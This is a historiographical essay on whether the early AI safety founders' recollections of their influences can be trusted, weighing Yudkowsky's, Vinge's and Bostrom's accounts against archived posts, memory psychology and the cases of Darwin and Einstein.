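# Founders' autobiographical accounts as evidence of what influenced AI safety

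## What have the founders said about their influences, and what is it used to prove?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence, especially systems more capable than people, from doing serious harm. It became a distinct field around 2000, and much of the writing about its origins relies on what a few participants have said. Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom have all said which books, people or arguments led them to think about machines smarter than humans, often decades afterwards. These are retrospective accounts, meaning what people say later about how they came to an idea, whether in a memoir, interview, talk or blog post. Readers can compare some of these accounts with surviving documents from the time.

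In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky described how he had reasoned eleven years earlier, when he wanted to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible. He called his younger self "Eliezer1997" and wrote speeches for him. Their main argument is that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. If p is the probability that life has a meaning, the expected value of an action is therefore p times its worth if life has a meaning. The ranking of actions is the same for every p above zero, so one may as well act as if life has a meaning. Eliezer1997 concluded that since humans have failed to work out what that meaning is, they should build something cleverer to find out. He also believed that consciousness, existence and morality were three linked "hard problems" beyond human minds.

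By 2008 Yudkowsky thought all this was badly wrong. He also distrusted his own account of it. He wrote that memory is rebuilt at each recall, and that he was piecing together old memories with his present mind. He told readers not to ask him to reread his old writings because that would be too painful.

Much of that writing is still online. In *Re: Boredom*, a mailing-list message of 5 February 1997, Yudkowsky concluded that an objective, self-justifying goal would require solving both the First Cause (how anything comes to exist) and the hard problem of conscious experience. He added a "hard problem of ethics" to these two. The 2008 essay has the same three problems, so he remembered them accurately. But the Eliezer1997 of the essay wants a superintelligence to discover the meaning of life, while the 1997 message is about engineering one, because he could point to the universe and to conscious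 experience but to nothing similar in ethics. He had written about discovery seven weeks earlier, in *Re: Vegetarianism and Ethics* (1996), where he argued that a perfect reasoner with no built-in goals would still give itself the goal of finding out what the ultimate goal is. The 2008 version may therefore blend positions he held at slightly different times, which readers couldn't tell from the essay alone.

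### The founders and their vocabulary

Vinge (1944–2024) was a science fiction writer who also taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, according to Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI 'Singularity,' has died*. He gave "singularity" its current sense of a point after which smarter-than-human minds make the future unpredictable to us. Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* reproduces the January 1983 *Omni* magazine page where he used the word in print. He wrote about the idea at greater length in *Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA symposium. In it he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and included human extinction among the possible results. In two interviews, one with Jayme Lynn Blaschke for the magazine *Strange Horizons*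 in 2003 and another from 2008, *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he recalled using the word on a panel at an AI conference in 1982.

People often confuse the singularity with a related idea, the "intelligence explosion", which the British statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than any human at intellectual tasks could design a still better machine, which could do the same, leading to runaway improvement. Vinge's singularity is mainly a claim about the limits of foresight, though he thought a mechanism like Good's was the likely cause.

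Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who has worked outside universities, was seventeen when he announced his essay "Staring Into The Singularity" in November 1996. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He at first assumed that a superintelligence would automatically be moral. After giving up that assumption, he used the name "Friendly AI", from 2000, for AI designed to have goals that are good for humans. He set out the programme in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which is more than 270 pages long. His fullest retrospective account is a series of 2008 essays that the site LessWrong later grouped as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*.

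Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, was at the London School of Economics when he wrote *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), which proposed a kind of philosophy aimed at prediction. He later became founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much wider readership. An interview by Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, lists his training as physics, computational neuroscience, mathematical logic and philosophy. He also wrote a history of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to go beyond human biological limits, which he had helped to organise (*A History of Transhumanist Thought*, 2005).

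Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wrote on the Extropians list, a transhumanist mailing list that started in 1991. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* repeats a list of notable members that also includes the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), Yudkowsky wrote that the mailing list's favourite topics were spectacular technology, futuristic science and psychology, anarcho-capitalist ethics and policy for the remote future. He also reported a complaint that members said too little about what to do now. In February 2000 he started his own list, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", to discuss the singularity and AI design. SL4 was stricter than the Extropians list. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), he called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, meant for advanced questions.

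Archives of both lists survive, but the early years of Extropians are not public. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, wrote in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) that subscribers had agreed to keep everything before 1998 private. Wei Dai, another former member, pointed out that the archive Muehlhauser had just uploaded contained posts from 1996 and 1997. Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong. The two messages in which the young Yudkowsky discusses the meaning of life date from that period.

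### Kinds of evidence

A contemporaneous record is a document that readers can date to the time of the events, such as an archived post, a letter, a notebook or a published paper. One example is Yudkowsky's announcement of 18 November 1996, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, which gives his "Interim Meaning Of Life" as getting to the singularity as fast as possible. He repeated the slogan in *The Religion of Arbitrary Value* in February 1997. So we know that he held this view, and when. He doesn't say in either message where he got it. People arguing on a mailing list are defending their opinions and have little reason to explain how they formed them, which is why historians of the field rely so heavily on what the founders said afterwards.

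Retrospective accounts differ in who shapes them. An essayist chooses what to tell, but an interviewee answers someone else's questions and may have given the same answers many times. Blaschke, for example, began by apologising to Vinge for a question that every interviewer asked. A journalist or editor also shapes profiles, radio talks and obituaries. *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), an obituary in *Locus*, the main trade magazine of science fiction, credits the 1993 paper with introducing the singularity, although the *Omni* page had discussed it ten years earlier.

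Some of the most useful evidence is recollection written down soon after the event. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the Extropians list on 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky described borrowing "True Names" from the library and reading, on page 47, Vinge's sentence about history reaching a singularity. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He said "Staring Into The Singularity" followed within months, which puts the reading in 1996, about two years before the message.

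Twirlip of Greymist (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, quotes an earlier message, sent on 30 November 1996, in which Yudkowsky said he had first met the singularity in Vinge's postscript to a story about a bookworm. The story is "Bookworm, Run!", which Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* reprints. The 1996 and 1998 messages therefore refer to the same book, and Yudkowsky sent the first in the same year he read it. This is strong evidence of where he met the idea, but the 1998 message is the only evidence for the moment of vocation on page 47.

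Web pages pose a different problem, because an author can keep changing them under the original date. "Staring Into The Singularity" is the worst example. A reader commenting on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* noticed that the essay, supposedly from 1996, mentions the Singularity Institute, which did not exist until 2000. Another reader could find no copy older than an update from 2000. The announcement proves that an essay of that name existed in November 1996, but the later text may not reflect what Yudkowsky thought at seventeen.

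Other authors, and Yudkowsky elsewhere, kept better records of when they wrote and revised their texts. *The Plan to Singularity* carries the copyright years 1999 and 2000, a modification date in April 2001 and a note that the founding of the institute had made much of it obsolete. Bostrom's 1997 paper lists two later revisions, in October 1997 and September 1998, but a historian who wants to know what he thought in April 1997 still has to work out which sentences were in the paper then.

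Occasionally a record survives that its author thought was lost. Dan Clemmensen, a contributor to the SL4 list, said in January 2002 that his first paper on the singularity, from 1996, was lost. The writer Damien Broderick had kept a copy of the paper, *Paths to the Singularity* (1996), and posted it to the list. His copy is version 1.243, marked as last updated in April 1996.

Yudkowsky has since disowned most of his early work, and on his website he calls everything dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". He is judging whether the ideas are right, which doesn't make the essays any weaker as evidence of what he believed in 1997.

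### What counts as influence

Saying that a book influenced someone is a causal claim. It means that without the book, they would have held the idea later, differently or not at all. A precursor is only an earlier author who said something similar, whether or not anyone later learned it from them.

Good's 1965 paper makes him a precursor of everyone who discussed runaway machine improvement in the 1990s, but it does not by itself show that any of them got the idea from him. They might have read him, read somebody who had, or worked it out on their own. Vinge told Blaschke that people who think about technical progress run into the problem "for the most part independently".

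Closer resemblance is tempting, and it can mislead. Muehlhauser's timeline quotes a 1982 paper in which Good says that 2,500 years have not brought philosophical problems near to solution, and suggests building an ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve them. Eliezer1997 makes the same proposal in the 2008 essay, complete with the 2,500 years. It looks like borrowing. But 2,500 years is roughly the age of Greek philosophy, so two people could easily choose the figure separately, and Yudkowsky wrote that speech in 2008, which makes it poor evidence of what he had read by 1997. The related argument about a meaningless life seems to have occurred to someone else as well. In the comments under a companion essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, one reader recalled using it on a roommate in 1994, seven years before coming across Yudkowsky's work. (That too is a recollection, fourteen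 years old when the reader wrote it down.)

A citation proves a little more than a resemblance, since it shows that the author knew the source by a certain date. Vinge's 1993 paper quotes Good at length, so Vinge knew Good's argument by then. But he had already sold a story about amplified intelligence in 1966 and talked about the singularity in 1982. In 2003 he said he had "discovered" Good's paper, which suggests he found it after having the idea, though he gave no date. People cite predecessors for many reasons, such as to be courteous or to show that serious scientists agree with them.

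Later admiration is even weaker evidence of influence, because people can come to admire a writer after they have made up their minds. Popular Science's obituary of Vinge described the leaders of the AI industry as "openly indebted" to him, without saying who had read what, or when. Influence without admiration also happens, and is harder to detect. The same obituary quotes the novelist John Scalzi saying that the singularity is now so familiar that it seems to have no progenitor, so someone could owe the idea to Vinge without ever having heard of him.

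### Two genealogies

A genealogy says which earlier people and movements an idea came from. AI safety has two popular ones. The first runs through mainstream science, from Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage, through Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, to Good. The second runs through science fiction and the transhumanist mailing lists. A participant's memoir, *My recollection of how this all got started*, fits the second and dates the community's beginning to SL4. The participant cannot remember what led to joining the Extropians list but is "pretty sure nanobots or cryonics were involved".

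Supporters of either story can quote the founders, sometimes the same founder. Yudkowsky's website credits "the famous statistician I. J. Good" with the term "intelligence explosion", and his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* opens with Good's thesis. His 1998 message credits Vinge with changing his life. These statements are compatible, since the website credit is about who coined a phrase and only the message, which is about what Yudkowsky read, is testimony about influence. A writer who wants a respectable scientific ancestry for the field can still quote the website credit as evidence of influence, and people do have political reasons to prefer one ancestry to the other.

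Muehlhauser's timeline shows how easily a list of precursors becomes a claim about who influenced whom. It mixes the two lines, listing Karel Čapek's robot play of 1921 and Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" alongside von Neumann, Turing and Good. Many entries refer the reader to later authors. The entry for Good's 1959 version of the intelligence explosion, for example, refers to Vinge and Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser wrote that the ideas had "passed from mind to mind" over many decades. The timeline establishes the order in which people published, but he offered almost no evidence that they got the ideas from one another.

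Wei Dai asked Muehlhauser whether the exercise had been worth the time, given that few readers cared about history for its own sake. Muehlhauser answered, in part, that it helps estimate how often people reach conclusions about AI risk independently. This seems to me the best reason to care about the founders' memories. Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all found the prospect of superhuman machines alarming, but we can count that as three independent judgments only if Yudkowsky and Bostrom came to the worry on their own, rather than by reading Vinge and finding him convincing.

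## How well do people remember how they came to believe something?

Most of what the founders read and discussed left no record, so a claim that one of them came to worry about AI independently usually rests on that person's memory. Psychologists have studied such memories for about a century, and their basic finding is that memory is reconstructive, meaning that people rebuild a past event from fragments and from what they believe now.

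In 1932, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported experiments in which people read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folktale that English readers found disjointed, and retold it after longer and longer gaps. According to *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, they reordered events, left out what did not fit their expectations and added causal connections they felt were missing. Later experimenters found the same distortions when people recalled the story alone or in pairs. The added connections should worry a historian most, because a claim of influence is also a claim about cause.

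*Defending the narrative self* discusses the psychologist Daniel Schacter's argument that many changes in memory are useful because people update their memories to serve present needs. If he is right, the errors in a memoir will tend to favour whatever story is useful to its author at the time of writing.

### Past opinions

In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman ran an experiment that involved people's own convictions rather than a folktale. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, called it "truly stunning". High school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including the busing of children to integrate schools racially. A week or two later they discussed busing in groups of four. Three members of each group shared an opinion, and the fourth was a student working for the experimenters, who had prepared arguments against that opinion. Most of the students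 who had favoured busing turned against it, and those who had opposed it became much milder in their opposition.

The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, and warned that they would check. Students who had not taken part in the discussion remembered accurately. Those who had once favoured busing recalled, on average, having opposed it more strongly than the original opponents did. None of them said the discussion had changed their mind. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought.

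People who change their minds this way can't report what influenced them, because they don't know their opinion changed. But these were teenagers who had marked their opinion about busing on a form, and someone who has defended a position in public for months probably remembers it better.

Adults make the same error over longer periods. Markus (1986), in *Stability and change in political attitudes*, studied Americans who were interviewed in 1973 and again in 1982. In 1982, they were also asked what they had thought in 1973, and on most issues their answers followed their current opinions more closely than the opinions they had given in 1973. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, a 2025 paper about working from home, reports a similar result for people's ratings of their own work. When a rating had changed, the rating people remembered giving was usually closer to their new one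 than to their original one.

The psychologist Michael Ross offered an explanation in 1989. People can rarely retrieve a past attitude directly, so they start from their present one and ask whether they are likely to have changed. To answer, they use what Ross called an implicit theory, an unstated belief about which personal qualities last. Most people assume that their opinions are stable, so they recall past opinions that resemble their present ones.

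People who believe they have changed make the opposite mistake and exaggerate the change. Michael Conway and Ross showed this in 1984 with students who signed up for a study skills course. All the students rated their skills at the start, and then some took the course while the rest stayed on a waiting list. The course did not improve grades. Yet the students who took it later remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, and the students on the waiting list did not. Those who took the course expected to have improved, and remembering their earlier skills as worse was the easiest way to see an improvement.

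Conversion stories carry the same risk. Someone who believes they changed a great deal may make their earlier self more foolish, or more confident in its folly, than it was. Yudkowsky's *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* is plainly a conversion story. A weakness of Ross's theory is that it can explain an error in either direction. *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection*, a study of how Romanians recalled their political and economic past, points out that Ross did not explore the conditions under which people apply one theory or another. This is less of a problem with memoirs, since the author usually says whether they think they changed.

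People who know how something turned out also tend to overestimate how likely it would have seemed beforehand, which is called hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He told some of them that a particular outcome had happened, and asked how likely each one would have seemed beforehand. People gave a higher probability to whichever outcome he had named, even when it was not the real one. Hindsight bias affects memory too. That same year Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth reported that people who had made predictions about President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow later remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the things they thought had happened.

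In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) replicated the effect both when comparing different people and when comparing a person's earlier and later answers. Estimates came back down when they asked people who knew the outcome to judge as if they did not, so people can set the knowledge aside to some extent.

*Hindsight bias* may be too broad a name, because it covers effects that can move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recalled expectations moved towards the outcome, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before it happened. The effect on recall is the one that matters for memoirs. Someone who listed superhuman AI among several dangers in the 1990s could easily remember, thirty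 years later, having singled it out. Vanity need not be the cause. *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?* describes the evidence for motivational explanations of hindsight bias as generally weak, and concentrates on simpler ones, such as people starting from the known result and not adjusting far enough back.

### Causes

Even a person who remembers their old opinion correctly may be wrong about what changed it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In their best-known demonstration, interviewers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone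 denied that it had mattered.

Another of their studies is less famous but much closer to the question of how a book influences its reader. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. They cut a description of the baby's messy crib for some students, a description of the baby for others, and both for a third group. The cuts made no detectable difference to how strongly the students said the extract had affected them. But 86% of those who had read about the crib wrongly said, a few minutes later, that the description had increased the impact.

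Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this position judge what would plausibly have caused their response, using ideas about cause and effect shared by those around them, rather than consulting a memory of their own thinking. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving subjects a job applicant's file and varying five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Subjects' reports of how the details had affected their estimate of her intelligence correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but for how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. People who had never seen the file and guessed what would matter were about as accurate as the subjects on each judgement. Critics objected to some of the statistics, and a reanalysis of this experiment found evidence that the subjects did have some access to their own reasoning.

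If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a founder's statement about which book persuaded them is about as reliable as a guess by someone who knows the field. They also expected reports to get worse with time, as people forget what really affected them and substitute more conventional causes. But they thought people would be right when the real cause was noticeable and plausible and had few plausible rivals. A teenager startled by one essay might meet those conditions, while someone persuaded over ten years of reading and argument would not.

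Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the experiments had mostly asked people for things they could not have known. In their model, people can report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory. Later they have to search long-term memory, which is less reliable, and if they never attended to something, they can only infer it. A subject in one condition cannot remember why people in another condition behaved differently, because the subject never made that comparison.

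Ericsson and Simon argue that people's reports of their thinking are sound when made promptly and about particular thoughts they actually had. Specific detail also makes a report more credible. In their example, a person is asked whether they solved a problem by setting subgoals. A bare "yes" is weak evidence, but if the person immediately describes a subgoal that fits the other evidence of how they solved the problem, the description probably came from memory.

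The psychologist Karl Duncker wrote that a report is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". Historians could apply this rule to interviews, so that if an interviewee doesn't mention I. J. Good, they wouldn't treat the omission as evidence that Good was unimportant to that person.

Recent research has found self-knowledge to be more accurate than Nisbett and Wilson did. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or films that differed on nine attributes. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Observers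 who saw all of a participant's choices estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did, so participants were doing more than making plausible guesses. Participants were less accurate about the method they had used to turn the weights into a choice.

This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Nisbett and Wilson. It gives little support to memoirs, though, because the participants answered straight after choosing and were asked about nine attributes the researchers had given them. Someone recalling years later why they took up a cause in their teens has no such list to work from.

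The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection differently. It argues that the stockings experiment shows people to be ignorant of the causes of their thinking, and that only the thinking itself is a proper object of introspection. This may well rescue introspection, but it concedes that people don't know the causes of their thinking, which a historian needs to know to trace influence.

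How fluently people explain their beliefs doesn't show how accurate the explanation is either. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) surveyed people's moral opinions on paper and used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. When people saw the altered survey moments later, 69% missed at least one of the reversals. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said.

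### Sources

Cryptomnesia is mistaking an idea for one's own because one has forgotten where it came from. Anecdotes about it go back a long way, mostly involving writers and composers accused of copying. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) says that most of these anecdotes have other possible explanations.

In 1989, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy tested in the laboratory how often people mistake others' ideas for their own. According to the psychologist Ronald Kellogg, quoted in The Marginalian (2014), groups of four students took turns naming examples of a category. Each student then tried to list the examples they had given, and afterwards to think of new ones. On the first task, 75% of students claimed at least one item that somebody else had given, and on the second, 70% offered at least one old item as new. Most students therefore made the mistake, but only in a small share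 of their responses, between 3% and 9% according to Plagiarism Today. The rate per response is more relevant to a historian who wants to know whether one particular idea was borrowed.

Other tasks produce higher rates of plagiarism. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) had people take turns with a "computer partner" to find words in a puzzle, and reported substantially more plagiarism than Brown and Murphy had found. The rate also varied with the length of the delay. The largest known effect comes from working on the idea. Earlier studies cited in Perfect and Stark's *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* found that people who improve someone else's idea are later far more likely to claim it as their own than people who only imagine it or hear it again. Perfect and Stark suspected that improving an idea makes it more personally relevant, so they had some participants improve ideas for their own use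 and others improve them for an older adult, but they found that personal relevance was not the reason.

*Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013) judges source monitoring the most plausible explanation for why people mistake other people's ideas for their own. People infer where a memory came from by what it is like, because they don't store its source with it. An idea they have worked on for a while feels much like one they thought of themselves. Intellectuals spend their careers improving other people's ideas, so they ought to be unusually prone to this mistake.

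People also make the opposite mistake and credit others with their own ideas. When experimenters ask them to recall a partner's answers, they often include some of their own, and these make up a larger share of what they recall than stolen ideas do in the usual test. A founder could therefore credit a predecessor with a thought that the predecessor never had. Nobody has run these experiments on ideas picked up from a book twenty years earlier, so we can't assume that the error rates from word lists apply to founders. Still, a sincere person can be wrong about having thought of something independently, and will have no sense of having forgotten anything.

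### Vivid scenes

Accounts of influence often include a specific scene, such as reading a particular sentence in a library. Both readers and the person remembering the scene tend to trust it when it is vivid.

On the morning after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch had students at Emory University write down how they had heard the news. Two and a half years later, 44 of them answered the same questions again. Neisser and Harsch, who published the results in 1992, scored how closely the second answers matched the first, from 0 to 7. The average score was 2.95, and eleven students were wrong about everything. The 44 students' average confidence was 4.17 out of 5. Only a quarter remembered filling in the first questionnaire. *The autobiographical IAT*, which reviews research on such memories, notes that the students' confidence did not fall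 even when it was clear that things had happened differently.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave researchers a chance to do this on a larger scale. *Visual memory* describes how Jennifer Talarico and David Rubin asked Duke University students about hearing the news and about something ordinary they had done around the same time. Over the next 32 weeks, the two kinds of memory became inconsistent at about the same rate, but the students lost confidence only in their memories of the ordinary event.

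William Hirst and colleagues surveyed people about their memories of the September 11 attacks one week, 11 months, 25 months and 119 months afterwards. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, in the first three years people forgot a good deal about how they had heard the news, and after that their accounts barely changed. They remained very confident throughout. News coverage and conversation tended to correct their mistakes about the attacks themselves, but mostly not their mistakes about where they had been and who had told them, since newspapers don't report those details.

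Historians usually prefer the earlier of two recollections, but these results support that preference only if the earlier one is very early. Most of the loss of accuracy happens in the first year or two. A scene written down two years after the event, like Yudkowsky's page 47, could already be wrong, and an interview given after twenty years may not be much less accurate than one given after five.

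Telling a story the same way many times does not make a founder's account more reliable. *The repetition of errors in recall* reviews four experiments in which people repeatedly tried to recall the same material. In one, they repeated an earlier error on 60% of trials, out of a possible maximum of 75%. Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, reused "The War of the Ghosts" and found that practice at recalling the story both strengthened and distorted people's memory of it. A well-rehearsed anecdote will be more detailed than a fresh one, but some of the extra detail may be false.

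### Youthful reading

Older people asked about their lives recall more from their youth than from the decades on either side, a pattern psychologists call the reminiscence bump. *Understanding the reminiscence bump*, a systematic review of 68 studies, places it between about ages 10 and 30.

The reminiscence bump extends to books. Steve Janssen, Antonio Chessa and Jaap Murre asked people in 2007 to name their three favourite books, films and records and say when they had first come across them. The dates clustered around young adulthood. *The connotation of “old”* describes this study alongside similar results for pop songs and footballers. The bump was largest for records. Favourite books were more often recent reads, perhaps because people play a record hundreds of times but read a book two or three times at most. Janssen and colleagues concluded that people take things in more deeply when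 young, and that returning to the same favourites later enlarges the effect.

*Popular music and movies as autobiographical memory cues* notes that music researchers define the reminiscence bump somewhat differently from other memory researchers, so the ages in different studies are not always comparable. Also, a person's favourite book may not have influenced them.

The reminiscence bump biases which memories come to mind but does not make them false. It may partly reflect real influence, if books read at sixteen shape people more than books read at forty. But a founder who lists influences will probably give too much weight to novels from adolescence and too little to later colleagues, technical papers and long arguments by email. Yudkowsky took up the subject in his teens, so we cannot tell whether he emphasises those years because they shaped him or because the bump would favour them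 anyway.

### Which parts of an account deserve trust

Memory still has value as evidence, and the best-known defence of it comes from Neisser himself. John Dean, President Nixon's former White House lawyer, testified to the Senate in 1973 about dozens of meetings on the Watergate cover-up. His recall seemed so exact that reporters called him a human tape recorder. It later emerged that Nixon had recorded the meetings, and in 1981 Neisser compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two of them. Almost everything Dean reported about the meeting of 15 September 1972 was wrong, including what Nixon said and what Dean said himself. Yet Dean was right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it. Neisser argued that Dean had remembered something true of the whole series of meetings as a single scene.

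So the most trustworthy part of an account is the gist of something that went on for a while. *Flashbulb Memories in the Communication of the Diagnosis of Visual Impairment* offers some support for this from outside politics. Researchers asked mothers twice, ten years apart, how doctors had told them of their child's condition. The second time, 53.3% described it in the same terms as before and another 44.7% kept the meaning but changed the words. This shows that the mothers were consistent, but not that their first accounts were accurate. A founder who says "I spent those years arguing about AI on a mailing list" is probably right. The gist of a former opinion is less reliable, as the busing experiment showed, and it is least reliable when the author describes a conversion.

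People remember dates poorly. The Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar recorded more than 2,000 events from his own life over six years and then tested his memory of them. The date alone was almost useless for recalling an event. People mostly work out dates from other things they know, such as which school they attended or which job they had. A date that someone ties to a move or a publication is therefore better evidence than a bare year, and historians can often check it. Muehlhauser's mistake about which years of the Extropians archive were private was an ordinary one.

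The details of a remembered scene deserve little trust, even when the scene is vivid. The scene may still be a fair summary of several occasions, as Dean's was.

When people describe where an idea came from, naming a source is stronger evidence than claiming to have had the idea independently. Someone who names a particular book most likely read it, especially if the book is obscure and naming it doesn't make them look better. Someone who says they had the idea independently is reporting that they don't remember a source, and a person who had forgotten the source would say the same thing.

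Claims about causes deserve the least trust because even a perfect memory could not settle them. A claim that a book influenced someone is partly about what would have happened without the book. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that people cannot use memory to answer questions about how they would have reacted in other circumstances, because the information was never there. Vinge's readers can remember reading him, but not what they would have believed if they hadn't.

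## What happens when scientists' memories of their discoveries are checked against their papers?

Historians of science can check some decades-old memories because a few scientists who described their discoveries late in life had kept notebooks and letters from the time.

### Darwin

In 1876 a German editor asked Charles Darwin for an account of how his mind had developed. Darwin began writing on 31 May, thinking it would amuse him and might interest his children. The manuscript, *Recollections of the Development of my mind & character*, later became his published autobiography. *Charles Darwin from his Autobiography* reprints the part on the origin of species, where he said that he opened his first notebook in July 1837 and "without any theory collected facts on a wholesale scale". He said he had worked on "true Baconian principles", a reference to Francis Bacon's advice to gather facts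 before generalising.

The notebook is full of theory. In its first pages Darwin speculated about why organisms reproduce sexually and why species die out, and a little further on he sketched a branching tree of descent. Later he wrote that "My theory would give zest to recent & Fossil Comparative Anatomy". *Early Writings of Charles Darwin* (Barrett and Gruber, 1974) contains the notebooks on man and mind that he started the following year. The psychologist Howard Gruber argued that Darwin had adopted and abandoned several theories before he reached natural selection. In an early one, simple living particles arise spontaneously and have a fixed lifespan, and the species descended from them die out when that lifespan ends.

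Darwin recalled in his autobiography that he read Thomas Malthus's essay on population "for amusement" in October 1838. Malthus had argued that populations outgrow their food supply, and Darwin remembered seeing at once that the resulting struggle would preserve favourable variations. His notebook has an excited entry on Malthus under 28 September, so after nearly forty years he had the date wrong by only a few days. But the insight came more slowly than he remembered. He took about two more months to set out the theory's principles compactly, and he first wrote plainly in December that nature makes species by the same means as breeders make domestic races. The autobiography places his insight about breeders before his reading of Malthus, though historians disagree about how far he had developed it by then.

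Darwin therefore remembered the book, the season and the book's importance correctly, but he compressed the reasoning and may have put it in the wrong order. He may have claimed to have worked without a theory to make his early research sound respectable, rather than because he misremembered. Elsewhere in the autobiography he admits that he can't resist forming a hypothesis on every subject. Victorian scientists admired Bacon's method, and critics had called Darwin's work speculative.

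Sulloway (1982), in *Darwin's Conversion*, argued that Darwin came to believe in evolution only after his voyage, once experts in London had examined his specimens. Darwin's private journal supports this, recording that the South American fossils and the Galápagos species had greatly struck him from about March 1837, five months after he got home. The popular story is that he discovered evolution in the Galápagos Islands when he noticed how the finches differed from island to island, but Darwin never claimed to remember this. He did not recognise many of the birds as finches, and he kept such poor records of where he had collected them that he later had to rely on his shipmates' collections.

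van Wyhe (2012) surveyed accounts of Darwin's life in every genre to find out where the Galápagos legend came from, and found that people had not always believed it. Before blaming a founder's memory for a false story, then, a historian should check that the founder told it.

### Einstein

Albert Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity does not mention the Michelson-Morley experiment by name, although physicists in the early twentieth century commonly believed that he had arrived at the theory by generalising from it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and found no sign of it.

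Einstein's later statements about the Michelson-Morley experiment conflict. *Einstein Chases a Light Beam* (2012) quotes the historian Gerald Holton, who found that they ranged from saying the experiment was "of considerable influence" on Einstein's work to saying it had a "negligible effect". In 1942 Einstein told Michelson's biographer that he had been more or less convinced of the principle of relativity before he knew of the experiment. By 1954 he could not remember whether he had known of it in 1905.

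Einstein's letters to his fiancée, Mileva Marić, suggest that he knew of the Michelson-Morley experiment before he wrote his 1905 paper. *On the role of the Michelson-Morley experiment* (van Dongen, 2009) compares these letters with his later statements. On 10 September 1899, Einstein told Marić that he had thought of a way to investigate how motion through the ether affects the speed of light in transparent bodies. Later that month he wrote that he had read a review article by the physicist Wilhelm Wien. The article describes thirteen experiments on the ether, including Michelson and Morley's, which it covers in two paragraphs. Einstein had therefore almost certainly come across the experiment about six years before his paper.

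The letters also fit a short talk Einstein gave at a Chicago school in May 1921, which survives as two typed pages made from a listener's shorthand. He said that as a young man he had wondered whether an experiment could detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and that as a student he had learned that others, particularly Michelson, had already tried. He seems to have told much the same story in Kyoto the next year, but only his interpreter's Japanese notes survive, and translators disagree about them. In one translation, Einstein says he learned of Michelson's result as a student and that it led him toward relativity. In another, he says only that it would have done so if he had known of it.

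Van Dongen considers that Einstein may have been flattering an audience in Michelson's home city, but he still trusts the Chicago account more than the later denials, because it agrees with the letters and because Einstein's philosophy had since changed. By the 1940s Einstein believed that physicists find the laws of nature through mathematical creativity, and other historians had already shown that this belief influenced his memories of how he developed general relativity. These reasons matter because the Chicago talk itself came about 22 years after Einstein read Wien's article.

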